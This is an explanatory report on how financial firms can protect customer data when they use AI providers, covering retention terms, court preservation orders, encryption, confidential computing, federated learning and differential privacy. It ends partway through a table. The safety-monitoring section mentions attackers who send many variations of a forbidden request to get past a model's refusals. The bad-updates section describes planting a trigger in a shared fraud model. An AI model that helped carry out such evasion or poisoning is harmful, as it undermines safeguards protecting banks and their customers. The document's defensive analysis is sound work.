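Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* ban training by default: "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services", where customer content means both prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow fine-tuning if it is solely for the customer's own use. OpenAI similarly promises not to share a customer's custom models with anyone else.

A provider that does not train on a customer's data may still store them. Under zero data retention, it discards prompts and answers once it has processed them. OpenAI offers this only to customers it approves, and not for fine-tuning jobs, uploaded files or large batches of requests. A bank with zero retention can therefore include a loan application in a prompt, but fine-tuning a model on its loan applications would not have the same protection. Even with zero retention, the chips may hold an encrypted cache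 of partly processed prompts for up to 24 hours. ChatGPT Enterprise saves chats until someone deletes them, and the shortest automatic limit a customer can set is 90 days, according to OpenAI.

Under Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), customers can audit the company at their own expense, normally once in 12 months, after both sides agree on the scope and dates. A bank that uses the model for a critical function would need to negotiate broader audit rights, because DORA requires unrestricted inspection rights. Anthropic deletes customer data within 30 days of the end of the contract, except what it needs to obey the law, settle a dispute or combat harmful use. The addendum's description of the data it covers lists "None" for special categories of personal data, so an insurer that plans to send doctors' notes should have that entry changed first.

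These promises are hard to enforce. A customer cannot normally see whether the company has kept a copy, and Anthropic's standard terms limit most damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A bank that spends $40,000 a month could recover at most $480,000, a small fraction of the €250 million breach in the earlier example. A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher limit. Anthropic can also change the standard terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively.

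### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can override a promise to delete data. The New York Times and other news publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. She reconsidered after OpenAI did not say whether it would keep deleted chats without an order. On 13 May she ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

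According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and to most customers of OpenAI's API. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, and API customers with zero-retention agreements. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that a district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June.

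OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), it still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains, most of them news sites.

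If an American bank had asked the model about a loan file on 1 May 2025, using the default settings, OpenAI would normally have removed the exchange from its logs by the end of the month. Because of the order, it could still have been holding the exchange in October. OpenAI said only a small, audited legal and security team could see the preserved data. The publishers then asked for 20 million anonymised consumer chats, and Wang called for further arguments after a hearing on 29 October. She later ordered OpenAI to hand over the chats, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

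Zero retention would have protected the bank in this case. Another court might not grant the same exemption, but it could not recover prompts the company had already discarded.

### Encryption and who holds the keys

OpenAI and Anthropic both encrypt stored data with AES-256, a standard cipher, and data in transit with TLS, the protocol that secures websites. Someone who steals a disk or taps the line gets unreadable data. But if the provider holds the keys, its staff can open the files, and so can an intruder who takes over an employee's account.

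A bank can reduce this risk by holding the encryption keys itself. Typically, each file has its own key, and a master key encrypts that key. The provider stores the encrypted file with its encrypted key, and to open the file its software has to send a request to whoever controls the master key. If the bank runs the key service, it can log each request and refuse suspicious ones. It can also destroy the master key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. If the master key is in the provider's key service, the bank sets the rules but has to trust the provider to follow them.

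Even when a bank or insurer holds the encryption keys, the provider's machines need a readable copy of the data while a model processes it. A model multiplies and adds the numbers that represent its input, which produces nonsense if the data is encrypted in the ordinary way. Ordinary encryption hides every pattern, so the encrypted forms of €42 and €43 have no visible connection. The readable copy exists for seconds when a model answers one question, but it would exist for two weeks during a training run like PRAGMA's.

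### Safety monitoring without the provider's own logs

Zero retention makes it harder for a model company to detect misuse. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work, and each may look harmless alone. For this reason, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) introduced a 30-day retention period for its most capable models from 9 June 2026. The rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and, as AWS (2026) notes, applied wherever Anthropic offered the models.

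Anthropic called its data retention rule "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers" in a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models and that regulated firms such as banks were unable to adopt them. Willing's claim that storing the data would have broken the GDPR is too broad, because the GDPR lets a supplier keep logs on a customer's behalf under suitable terms. But a bank might have to notify its clients and amend their contracts before another company could hold their data.

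Both model companies then designed systems that scan logs in storage the customer controls. OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing, in August. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), when the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity but its staff do not see the conversation. Images flagged as possible child abuse are an exception, because US law requires companies to report them.

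Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, which the company designed with more than 100 customers, including a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Wells Fargo's security chief praised the system, though his bank had helped shape it. The system entered public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, writes that it sends the customer's security team alerts that contain neither prompts nor answers. The alerts can also help the bank, for example if someone has stolen an employee's login.

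Anthropic does not charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for storage. A million loan files of 20,000 tokens each take up about 80 gigabytes. At a typical cloud price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, storing them costs about $2 a month, plus charges for reading and writing.

The scanner still has to read the conversations, so the bank has to trust whoever runs it, which is AWS for Amazon Bedrock customers. A court can also order the bank to preserve or produce its own logs. Model companies can still change their policies. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to withdraw zero retention on particular models from individual customers, with written notice.

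### Sovereign clouds

Choosing a region in a model company's settings gives a bank limited control over where its data goes. OpenAI both stores and processes content locally in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates, and charges 10% extra for this on eligible models released since 5 March 2026. Account and usage data can still leave the chosen region.

The big American cloud companies go further in their European services. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It is separate from AWS's other regions, and EU residents operate it through German companies led by EU citizens. AWS says the service could keep running if it lost its connection to the rest of the world. Amazon remains the ultimate owner. Microsoft has made a smaller change to its ordinary European cloud, where staff based in Europe can approve and monitor remote access by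 engineers elsewhere.

Google and Microsoft also supply technology to clouds that European companies run. In France, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's software, while Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's. In December 2025, S3NS obtained France's strictest cloud certificate, which limits non-European shareholders to 24% each and 39% in total.

These arrangements make it harder for an administrator in another country to read the data or switch off the service. Critics object that the CLOUD Act may still apply to an Amazon subsidiary. AWS replies that its machines give its staff no technical way to read customers' data while it is being processed. If that is true, the owner's nationality matters less. European ownership deals with the legal objection more directly, but S3NS and Bleu still need software updates from Google and Microsoft. If the US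 government banned those updates, the services could keep running for a while but would become less secure.

Alex McMullan of Everpure told Reuters that banks were considering sovereign clouds owned and operated in their home markets, according to AsiaOne. AWS's service would not meet that description. PYMNTS's *Banks Confront the Cloud Contracts Built for Yesterday* reports that the Dutch central bank is leaving AWS for a domestic supplier, largely because of concerns about data sovereignty and AI. A bank that does the same should check which models the new supplier offers, because developers of closed models decide where those models can run. The new supplier's administrators may also be able to read the bank's data.

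### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while a model is using them. Suppose an insurer wants a model on rented machines to summarise injury claims.

1. **Protected memory.** The provider starts a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and the processor encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The provider's administrators can see only encrypted memory. Nvidia's H100 blocks outside access to its own memory and encrypts data that travel between it and the processor.
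2. **Attestation.** The chip calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software it has loaded and signs it with a private key that the manufacturer built in. The insurer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it approved. If someone had added one line that copied prompts to a log, the hash would be different.
3. **Key release.** If everything matches, the insurer's key service sends the decryption key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected memory.
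4. **Computation.** The software decrypts the claims there, runs the model and encrypts the summaries before sending them out.
5. **Deletion.** When the machine shuts down, the chip discards its memory key, so anything left in memory is unreadable. Encrypted files on disk remain until someone deletes them, but the provider cannot open them without the insurer's key.

The same method can hide a model's parameters from the organisation using it. A model company could therefore run a closed model on a bank's machines without giving the bank a copy.

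The insurer now has to trust the chip maker and the approved software. Attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code is safe. If a model company keeps its code secret, the insurer needs an independent auditor to inspect it and publish the expected hash. Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server could defeat some of these protections, and Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop such attacks.

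The slowdown is usually small when a model answers questions. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues measured a 4 to 8% loss of throughput on H100 chips, and the loss shrank with longer inputs and larger batches. On Intel processors, throughput fell by less than 10% and delays rose by less than 20%.

Moving data on and off the chip causes a much larger slowdown, because the system has to encrypt every transfer. *PipeLLM* (2025) found that throughput on an H100 fell by as much as 88.2% with OPT-66B, an older model too large for the chip's memory. The researchers cut the loss to under 20% by predicting which data the chip would need and encrypting it in advance.

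Protecting training on several chips is harder still, because the chips constantly exchange updates. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that protection made each training step on four chips take 8 times as long on average, and 41.6 times in the worst case. If PRAGMA's largest run slowed down eightfold, it would take 16 weeks instead of two and cost about $202,000 instead of $25,000. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt the links between chips in hardware, and Nvidia says they run almost as fast with protection as without it. A bank should time a short training run on the chips it plans to rent before it commits to a long one.

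### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a provider compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. In a simplified example, a bank wants a provider to add payments of €40 and €25 without seeing them. The bank adds a secret number to each payment, 1,000 to the first and 700 to the second, and sends 1,040 and 725. The provider returns the sum, 1,765, and the bank subtracts the total of its secret numbers, 1,700, to get €65.

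Real schemes can also multiply encrypted values, which a model needs. They add a little random noise to each encrypted value, and the noise grows with every calculation, particularly multiplication. The system has to run a slow procedure to refresh the encrypted value before the noise makes the result unusable. Engineers also have to replace any functions in the model that use other operations with approximations that use only addition and multiplication. The encrypted data take up far more space than the original data.

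*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (2026) reports how slowly Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, ran on eight consumer graphics chips when part of its input was encrypted. The input could contain up to 4,096 tokens, but only the last 128 were encrypted. Each token of the answer took 33 seconds, so a 1,000-token summary would take more than nine hours. The 20,000-token loan file from the earlier example would exceed the input limit.

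Banks are helping to make the method faster. In *EncryptedLLM*, De Castro, Escudero and colleagues (2025) at JPMorgan used graphics chips to run GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on encrypted input more than 200 times as fast as on an ordinary processor. Training a language model on encrypted data would take far more computation than running one, because training repeats the calculation over a huge number of examples and also updates the parameters.

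Financial firms have mostly tried homomorphic encryption on tasks simpler than running a language model. Around 2019, IBM and the Brazilian bank Bradesco used encrypted account data to predict which customers would need a loan, and reported the same accuracy as without encryption. Later, in Singapore's government-backed sandbox for privacy technology, Mastercard tested encrypted queries about suspected financial crime across four countries. An investigator could ask whether another institution had flagged an account without revealing which account. A lookup or a small credit formula needs far fewer calculations than a language model, so the slowdown from encryption is easier to accept.

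### The protections compared

| Protection | Threat removed | Threat left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-training and deletion terms | Provider's permitted use of the data for its own models | Hidden breaches of contract, court orders, changed terms | Legal work and audits |
| Zero retention | Old prompts in the provider's logs | Exposure during processing | Approval and fewer features |
| Encryption with the provider's keys | Stolen disks and tapped lines | Provider's staff and intruders with their access | Usually included |
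| Customer-held storage and keys | Provider's staff opening stored copies | Readable data during computation, court orders to the customer | Storage fees and a key service to run |
| Sovereign cloud | Access by staff abroad | Local staff, foreign parent companies or software | Depends on the provider |
| Confidential computing | Provider reading data in use | Chip flaws, physical attacks, unsafe approved code | 4–8% of throughput for answers on H100s, but an average eightfold slowdown for training on four chips |
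| Homomorphic encryption | Provider reading data at any stage | Stolen keys, incorrect results | 33 seconds per output token for a 7-billion-parameter model |

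## Training one model across institutions without sharing records

Protecting data from an outside provider does not help a bank that has too little data. A bank with 50,000 customers, as in the earlier example, might see only 50 fraud cases a year. Other banks have more cases, but secrecy duties, privacy law and competition usually stop them from handing over the records.

Federated learning trains one model across several institutions, which exchange changes to the model instead of customer records. Each institution still trains on its own customers' data and needs a legal basis for doing so.

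### Federated averaging

Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the standard algorithm, federated averaging, in 2016 for training models on mobile phones. In each round, a coordinator, called the "hub" in FinRegLab's *FAQ Federated Machine Learning in Anti Financial Crime Processes* (2020), sends every bank the same model. Each bank trains the model on its own records and sends back the new parameters. The coordinator averages them in proportion to each bank's number of records and uses the result to start the next round.

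Suppose three banks have 1,000,000, 200,000 and 50,000 customers, with one record for each customer. The total is 1,250,000, so the banks' weights are 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. After local training, one of the model's parameters is 0.50 at the largest bank, 0.20 at the middle one and −0.40 at the smallest. The new shared value is:

0.80 × 0.50 + 0.16 × 0.20 + 0.04 × (−0.40) = 0.400 + 0.032 − 0.016 = 0.416

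The coordinator does the same for every other parameter. If each bank took only one training step per round, using all its records, the average would match one step on the combined records. But the banks might then have to exchange models thousands of times, so they usually train for longer between exchanges. This reduces the traffic but lets their models drift apart, and the average may then be a poor model even if each bank's model is good.

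The traffic is manageable for a short run. A model with a billion parameters, like the largest version of PRAGMA, takes up about 2 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Each bank would send and receive that much in every round, for a combined total of about 80 gigabytes over 20 rounds.

### What the smallest bank gains

The smallest bank's own records gave a value of −0.40, but the average it gets back is 0.416. The other two banks alone would have averaged 0.45, so the smallest bank's records lowered the result by only 0.034. In return, it gets a model trained on about 1,250 fraud cases a year instead of 50.

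That is a good exchange if its customers suffer the same kinds of fraud as everyone else. But if the bank mainly serves farmers, who receive most of their income after the harvest, the value of −0.40 may have suited them, and the shared model may wrongly flag their largest payments of the year. Giving the three banks equal weight would lower the average to 0.10, but each record at the smallest bank would then count 20 times as much as one at the largest.

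The smallest bank could instead fine-tune the shared model on its own records, but it would still have too few fraud cases to check the result. All three banks could test the shared model on their own cases and add up the results, although the total would mostly reflect the largest bank's customers.

An experiment on real loans suggests that small participants benefit from federated training. *FedIncome* (2026) split more than a million loans from the US online lender LendingClub into 50 groups by state, as if each state were a separate lender, and trained a model to estimate borrowers' incomes. On loans from a later period, the best federated model explained 60.8% of the variation in income (an R² of 0.608), compared with 61.9% for a model trained on all the loans together. Federated training beat training on one state's loans alone for states of every size, and the states with the least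 data gained most. However, one company had collected all the loans, so the experiment avoided most of the differences in forms and definitions that would exist between separate lenders.

### Different facts about the same customers

The three banks above keep similar records on separate sets of customers. In vertical federated learning, institutions hold different facts about the same people. A bank might have drivers' payments and an insurer their claims, and together they might predict which drivers will default on a car loan.

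Institutions that want to train a model on their combined data about shared customers first have to find those customers without showing each other their full lists. In one method, private set intersection, each institution scrambles its customer identifiers with a secret key and passes them to the other, which scrambles them again with its own key. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so a shared customer ends up with the same code on both lists. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) surveys such matching methods for detecting financial crime.

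Matching has two weaknesses. A small difference in spelling produces a completely different code, so the institutions need to clean up names and addresses first or use a reliable common identifier. The bank also learns from successful matches which of its customers have a policy with the insurer.

Each institution then trains half of the model. Suppose the bank's half gives a customer a score of 0.8 and the insurer's half gives −0.3. The sum is 0.5, which a standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−0.5), converts to a 62% chance of default. If the customer did default, the error is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. The bank sends this error to the insurer, and both use it to adjust their halves.

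But the insurer can now tell that the customer defaulted, because the error would have been −0.62 if the customer had repaid. Homomorphic encryption can hide the errors from the insurer, but it makes training much slower. Both institutions also have to take part in every later prediction, whereas a bank that used federated averaging can run the finished model alone.

### How an update can reveal a record

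A bank's update can contain its customers' data. Suppose a simple fraud model multiplies a payment's amount by one parameter and its hour by another, then adds a third. A bank trains it on a single payment of €42 at 20:00. Training changes each of the first two parameters in proportion to the error times that parameter's input, and the third in proportion to the error alone. If the error is 0.5, the changes are proportional to 21, 10 and 0.5. Anyone who sees the changes can divide the first two by the third and recover the amount, 42, and the hour, 20.

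An update based on 50,000 records mixes them together, which makes individual records much harder to recover. An attacker has to search for a set of records that would have produced the same update. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this for small batches of images and text. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warns of the same danger in financial data in *Project Aurora* (2023), its study of money laundering.

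Banks can reduce the risk by training on many records before sending each update, though their models then drift further apart. They can also add noise to the updates, which makes the model less accurate, or hide each bank's update from the coordinator.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides each update and reveals only the sum. In the three-bank example, each bank first multiplies its value by its weight. Each pair of banks then agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its weighted value and the other subtracts from its own. Here the largest and middle banks share 5, the largest and smallest share 2, and the middle and smallest share 7.

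| Bank | Weighted value | Secret numbers | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.400 | +5 + 2 | 7.400 |
| Middle | 0.032 | −5 + 7 | 2.032 |
| Smallest | −0.016 | −2 − 7 | −9.016 |

The coordinator adds up the last column and gets 0.416, because the secret numbers cancel out. Real systems draw the secret numbers from such a large range that the coordinator can't infer anything about a bank's real value from the one it sends.

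If the smallest bank disconnects before sending anything, the other two values add up to 9.432, which is useless. To prevent this, the banks give one another pieces of their secrets in advance, so the banks still connected can remove the leftover numbers. This takes extra messages and computing. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from three with three banks to 78 with 13.

Secure aggregation works poorly in a very small group. If only two banks take part, each can subtract its own value from the sum to find the other's. With three, any two can work together to expose the third. Secure aggregation also doesn't protect data that the finished model has memorised. Every bank receives the model's parameters in every round, so a rival can run membership inference on its own machines for as long as it likes.

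### Trials on artificial payments

The largest trials in finance have used synthetic data, artificial records made to resemble real ones. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, worked with 13 institutions, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo, to train a fraud model on ten million artificial transactions. Finextra's *Google Cloud joins with Swift in fight against fraud* reports that only what the model had learned left each institution and that Swift managed the central server. PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner on AI Model Training* reports that the design included secure aggregation.

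The model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. Swift's announcement does not give the detection rates, so the rate could have risen from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. In a separate test, the institutions checked one another's information about suspicious accounts in real time. Swift said it would use real transactions in a second phase, but no results from that phase appear to be public.

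*Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial that shows more clearly where the gain can come from. The team, which included staff from Nvidia, JPMorgan, BNY and Royal Bank of Canada, simulated five banks with 200,000 artificial payments each, of which 0.5 to 0.6% were fraudulent. They created four types of fraud, such as a large payment from an account only hours old, and no bank's training data contained all four.

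Models each trained at a single bank had an average F1 score of 0.643, compared with 0.903 for the federated model and 0.925 for a model trained on all the payments together. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both precision and recall are high. The federated model converged within three to five rounds and scored above 0.94 on some types of fraud that were missing from a bank's own training data.

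Most of the improvement comes from fraud types missing from some banks' data. The result shows that banks can teach one another about these types, but a bank that already sees every common type would probably gain much less than 40%. The researchers also generated each type with a fixed rule, which is easier to learn than the behaviour of criminals who change their methods.

Project Aurora tested ways to detect money laundering, which often involves several banks. The BIS simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses through 29 institutions in six countries. It compared federated learning with central pools, in which institutions encrypted identifiers and added noise to payments before sharing the data. It also tested a hybrid, in which each country had its own pool and the countries trained a model together by federated learning.

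| Arrangement | Launderers found | Fall in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Each institution alone, fixed rules | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| Each institution alone, machine learning | Over 50% | About 40% |
| National pools | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| Cross-border pool | About 75% | 80% |
| National pools with federated learning | 70% | Over 75% |
| Federated learning between institutions | Slightly under 70% | 40% |

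Much of the improvement over fixed rules came from machine learning and did not require institutions to cooperate. Federated learning between institutions reduced false alarms no more than machine learning at each institution alone. Its detection rate is uncertain. In the BIS's detailed results, the rate is slightly below the hybrid's, but according to the summary it is twice that of the fixed rules, which would make it at most 50%. If the summary is right, federated learning between institutions also found no more launderers than machine learning at each institution alone.

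Federated learning can miss criminal activity that spans several banks, and better averaging cannot fix this. If a criminal moves money through accounts at three banks, each bank applies the shared model only to its own payments and sees one ordinary-looking transfer. The operator of a payment system already sees transfers between banks, and BIS's *Project Hertha* tested how much analysis at that level could add to what banks find alone.

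### Real records and live use

BIS's *Project Aurora*, a web page last updated in July 2025, announced a second phase that would include tests in real conditions. It had no results to report yet.

Banking Circle, a bank that handles payments for other financial firms, wanted to use its European money-laundering detection system in the United States, but payments differ there and it had difficulty transferring data. It therefore trains the model on European records without moving them and adapts it to the US market. Improvements from the US model feed back into the European one. Flower's *Federated AI for financial institutions* reports that precision rose by 65% and recall by 25% in initial testing. Flower, which supplies the software, lists the system as a production example, but the reported gains were measured before full use.

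Banking Circle's system connects parts of one company, so it avoids the hardest problems of cooperation between rivals. FedIncome also used one lender's records, and only in an experiment. None of these projects put a federated model trained by competing banks into live use.

### Different customers and labels

Rival banks may define fraud differently. One might count every payment a customer disputes, while another counts only cases an investigator confirms. If investigators confirm 400 of 1,000 disputes, the first bank would record two and a half times as much fraud as the second from the same events. Averaging their models would produce one that fits neither definition. PYMNTS's *New Forum Wants Banks Speaking the Same Fraud Language* (2026) argues that the US payments industry has enough fraud data but does not agree on what the data mean. X9, a US standards body for finance, has set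 up a forum to address this.

Common definitions would solve much of the problem, but banks would have to relabel old cases, and their files may not contain enough detail to do so. Aurora avoided this work by assuming that all 29 institutions used the same fields and had no missing data.

A method called FedProx is meant to handle differences between banks' customers. It penalises a bank's model for moving too far from the shared one during local training. If the penalty is too strong, the model learns little from the bank's own records. FedProx scored 0.903 in Roth and colleagues' test, the same as ordinary averaging, but their five banks had equal amounts of data and fairly similar customers.

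A bank may also have to replace a fraud model that works well, because many such models are collections of decision trees, which have no matching parameters to average. Roth and colleagues chose neural networks partly for this reason.

### Bad updates

One participant can spoil the model for everyone. In the three-bank example, the two larger banks contribute 0.432 to the average. If the smallest bank sends −10.8 instead of −0.40, it contributes −0.432 and the shared value becomes zero. It could also claim to have five million customers, which would raise its weight from 0.04 to 0.81. A bank could send very inaccurate values by accident, for example if it records payments in cents while the others use euros.

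The coordinator can limit the size of updates or use the median instead of the average. The median of the three original values is 0.20, and it stays at 0.20 if the smallest bank sends −10.8. But it would also stay at 0.20 if that bank sent any other value below 0.20, so a bank with unusual customers would lose what little influence it had.

These checks also require the coordinator to see each bank's update, which secure aggregation prevents. Banks can attach a cryptographic proof that a hidden update is within the limit, but this takes more computing. If they trust the chip's maker, they can instead average the updates using confidential computing, so that software checks the updates and no person sees them.

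Limits on the size of changes to a model will not catch a careful attacker. A dishonest employee could train a bank's local model to approve any payment with a certain reference, using changes small enough to look normal. Roth and colleagues assumed that every participant was honest, so their results don't show how well a federated fraud model would withstand such an attack.

### Rivals with little reason to help

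The largest bank in the example supplies 80% of the records, but the number of fraud cases it can train on grows only from 1,000 to 1,250 a year, while the smallest bank's grows 25-fold. Helping the smallest bank may even hurt the largest. When one British bank improves its defences, criminals move to less secure providers, often smaller banks and fintechs, according to *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025). If those providers catch up, some of the criminals may return to the larger bank.

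Large banks also have reasons to cooperate. Stolen money often goes to an account at another bank, so the victim's bank benefits when the other bank spots that account. Since October 2024, British rules have normally split the cost of reimbursing scam victims equally between the two banks. Major British banks were already sharing data on fraudulent applications in 2004, through a syndicate run by the company Jaywing.

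Small banks could pay large ones for contributing to the model. The group could measure each bank's contribution by retraining the model without that bank and seeing how much worse it gets. With 13 banks, that would take 13 extra training runs, and the members would still have to agree on a price. Banks can cooperate more easily on fraud than on credit, because a better credit model helps a bank win customers from its rivals.

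Regulators can also encourage cooperation, though not necessarily through federated learning. Five banks in Singapore have begun pooling transaction data so that AI can find scam patterns one bank might miss, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). The Monetary Authority of Singapore plans to start studying a shared detection system in 2027. In the United States, FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime agency, has clarified what banks may share to stop scams. Pape (2026), in *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, reports that the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, welcomed this but wants Congress to write protection for such sharing into law. Direct sharing is better for an urgent warning about one account, because a federated model would need another round of training before it could use the information.

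### Whether updates are personal data

Updates are not necessarily anonymous legally just because they contain no names. If an authority applied the EDPB's anonymity test for trained models to updates, an update based on a few records might fail, while a sum over a million customers might pass. The BIS called for legal clarity on how to classify data that such techniques protect.

The ruling in *EDPS v SRB* may help a coordinator that receives only masked numbers, but it helps the bank less, because the bank still holds the records behind its update. The cautious course is to treat updates as personal data, which means signing contracts with the coordinator and using transfer safeguards if updates go abroad. This legal work makes the method less appealing. In a country with strict location rules, treating updates as personal data could prevent a bank from taking part. Before joining, a bank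 can test whether its updates reveal personal data by trying to reconstruct customers' records from them, though a failed attempt would not prove that the updates are anonymous.

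## Adding noise and generating synthetic records

Differential privacy adds random noise to a computation so that the result depends very little on any one person's data. This limits what any attack can reveal about that person, including attacks nobody has invented yet, so it goes further than testing a model with known attacks. A bank can use it to train a model or to generate synthetic data that it might then show to outsiders.

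### The meaning of epsilon

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that only one contains a certain customer's data. Noise makes a training method M random, so the same data can lead to many different models. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, adding or removing one customer changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e to the power ε (epsilon), plus a tiny allowance δ (delta). A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The examples below do not always include δ.

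Suppose a lender trains a model on defaulters' files, and someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbour's file was among them. The odds are 1 to 1, and studying the model can raise them to at most e^ε to 1. If ε is 1, the limit is 2.72 to 1, or a 73% chance. If ε is 8, the limit is 99.97%. Someone who starts at 1% can reach at most 2.7% if ε is 1 and 97% if ε is 8.

Actual leakage is often well below these ceilings. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a model that recognises handwritten digits. With a guarantee of ε = 10, the highest estimate of actual leakage was about 2.7, which would raise an attacker's belief that a record was in the training data from 50% to 94%. A bank could accept a looser guarantee on such evidence, but it would again be relying on future attacks being no stronger than today's.

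The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. Revolut's customers averaged roughly 900 events each. If a method protects each event with an ε of 1, the ε for a whole customer can rise to 900, which makes the guarantee worthless. The bank has to treat a customer's entire history as one unit.

Noise can also be added before an institution receives the data. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) uses randomised response, in which each customer's answer is sometimes deliberately false. At an ε of 1, the customer's software reports the true answer to a yes-or-no question 73% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If 20% of customers belong to a minority, about 36% of the answers to a question about membership will be yes. The insurer knows the error rate, so it can calculate the 20% figure without knowing which customers belong to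 the minority. This could help an insurer that wants to test its prices for bias but doesn't hold data on ethnic origin.

### Private training, step by step

The standard method for training a model privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Google and Meta have both used it, according to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026). A gradient is the list of changes to a model's parameters that would most quickly reduce its error on an example. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the parameters accordingly. DP-SGD changes this procedure:

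1. The software draws a random batch of customers and computes a separate gradient for each.
2. It clips the gradients, which means shrinking any that exceed a set length. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 6 shrinks to 1, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. It divides the total by the batch size and updates the parameters.
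5. A program called a privacy accountant adds the cost of this step to the total ε. Training stops when the budget runs out.

Clipping caps what any customer can contribute to a step, and the noise hides a contribution of that size.

The accounting matters because training takes thousands of steps. If each of 10,000 steps has an ε of 0.01, simple addition gives a total of 100. A tighter standard formula gives about 5.8 if δ is one in 100,000. Newer accounting methods give an even tighter total by tracking how the privacy loss is distributed, as *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) explains.

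For the same level of privacy protection, noise disrupts training less at large institutions. The noise does not grow with the batch size, so a larger batch dilutes it. Each customer also appears in a smaller share of a large bank's batches, which reduces the privacy loss. *FSL-BDP* (2026), a paper on credit models that several lenders train together, calculates this share as the batch size divided by the lender's number of records. With batches of 1,000, the share is 2% for a bank with 50,000 customers and 0.004% for one with 26 million, so the smaller bank has to add more noise to reach the same ε.

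### Why rare cases lose most

Suppose a batch has 10,000 borrowers, of whom 2% are over 75 and 1% default. It will contain about two borrowers over 75 who default. After clipping to a length of 1, their gradients add up to at most 2, while those of borrowers who repay can add up to about 9,900. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would barely affect the larger total, but it is at least half the size of the total for the older borrowers who default.

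Clipping makes this worse because it shortens the longest gradients most, and these usually come from unusual cases, where the model is most wrong. Fraud is rare as well as unusual, so both effects apply to it.

The usual remedy for rare cases is to give them more weight in training. *Bayesian Pseudo Posterior Mechanism for Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) cites a test in which weighting worked well in ordinary training but did very badly with DP-SGD. One likely reason is that clipping removes extra weight applied beforehand. If the bank applies the weight after clipping, one customer can influence the result more, so the bank has to add more noise.

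Accuracy may not decline smoothly as noise increases. The theoretical analysis in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) finds a sharp change between noise that doesn't harm classification accuracy and noise that does. A lender that has tested ε at 8 and 4 should therefore test 2 as well. It should also check accuracy separately for each group, because the people most exposed to membership inference are often outliers, who may also get the least accurate credit decisions.

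### Private language models

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from the start with DP-SGD at an ε of 2. Google used 2,048 of its own chips and batches of about 518,000 text sequences. The table compares the model's scores, in per cent, with those of an ordinary Google model of the same size and of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
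|---|---|---|---|
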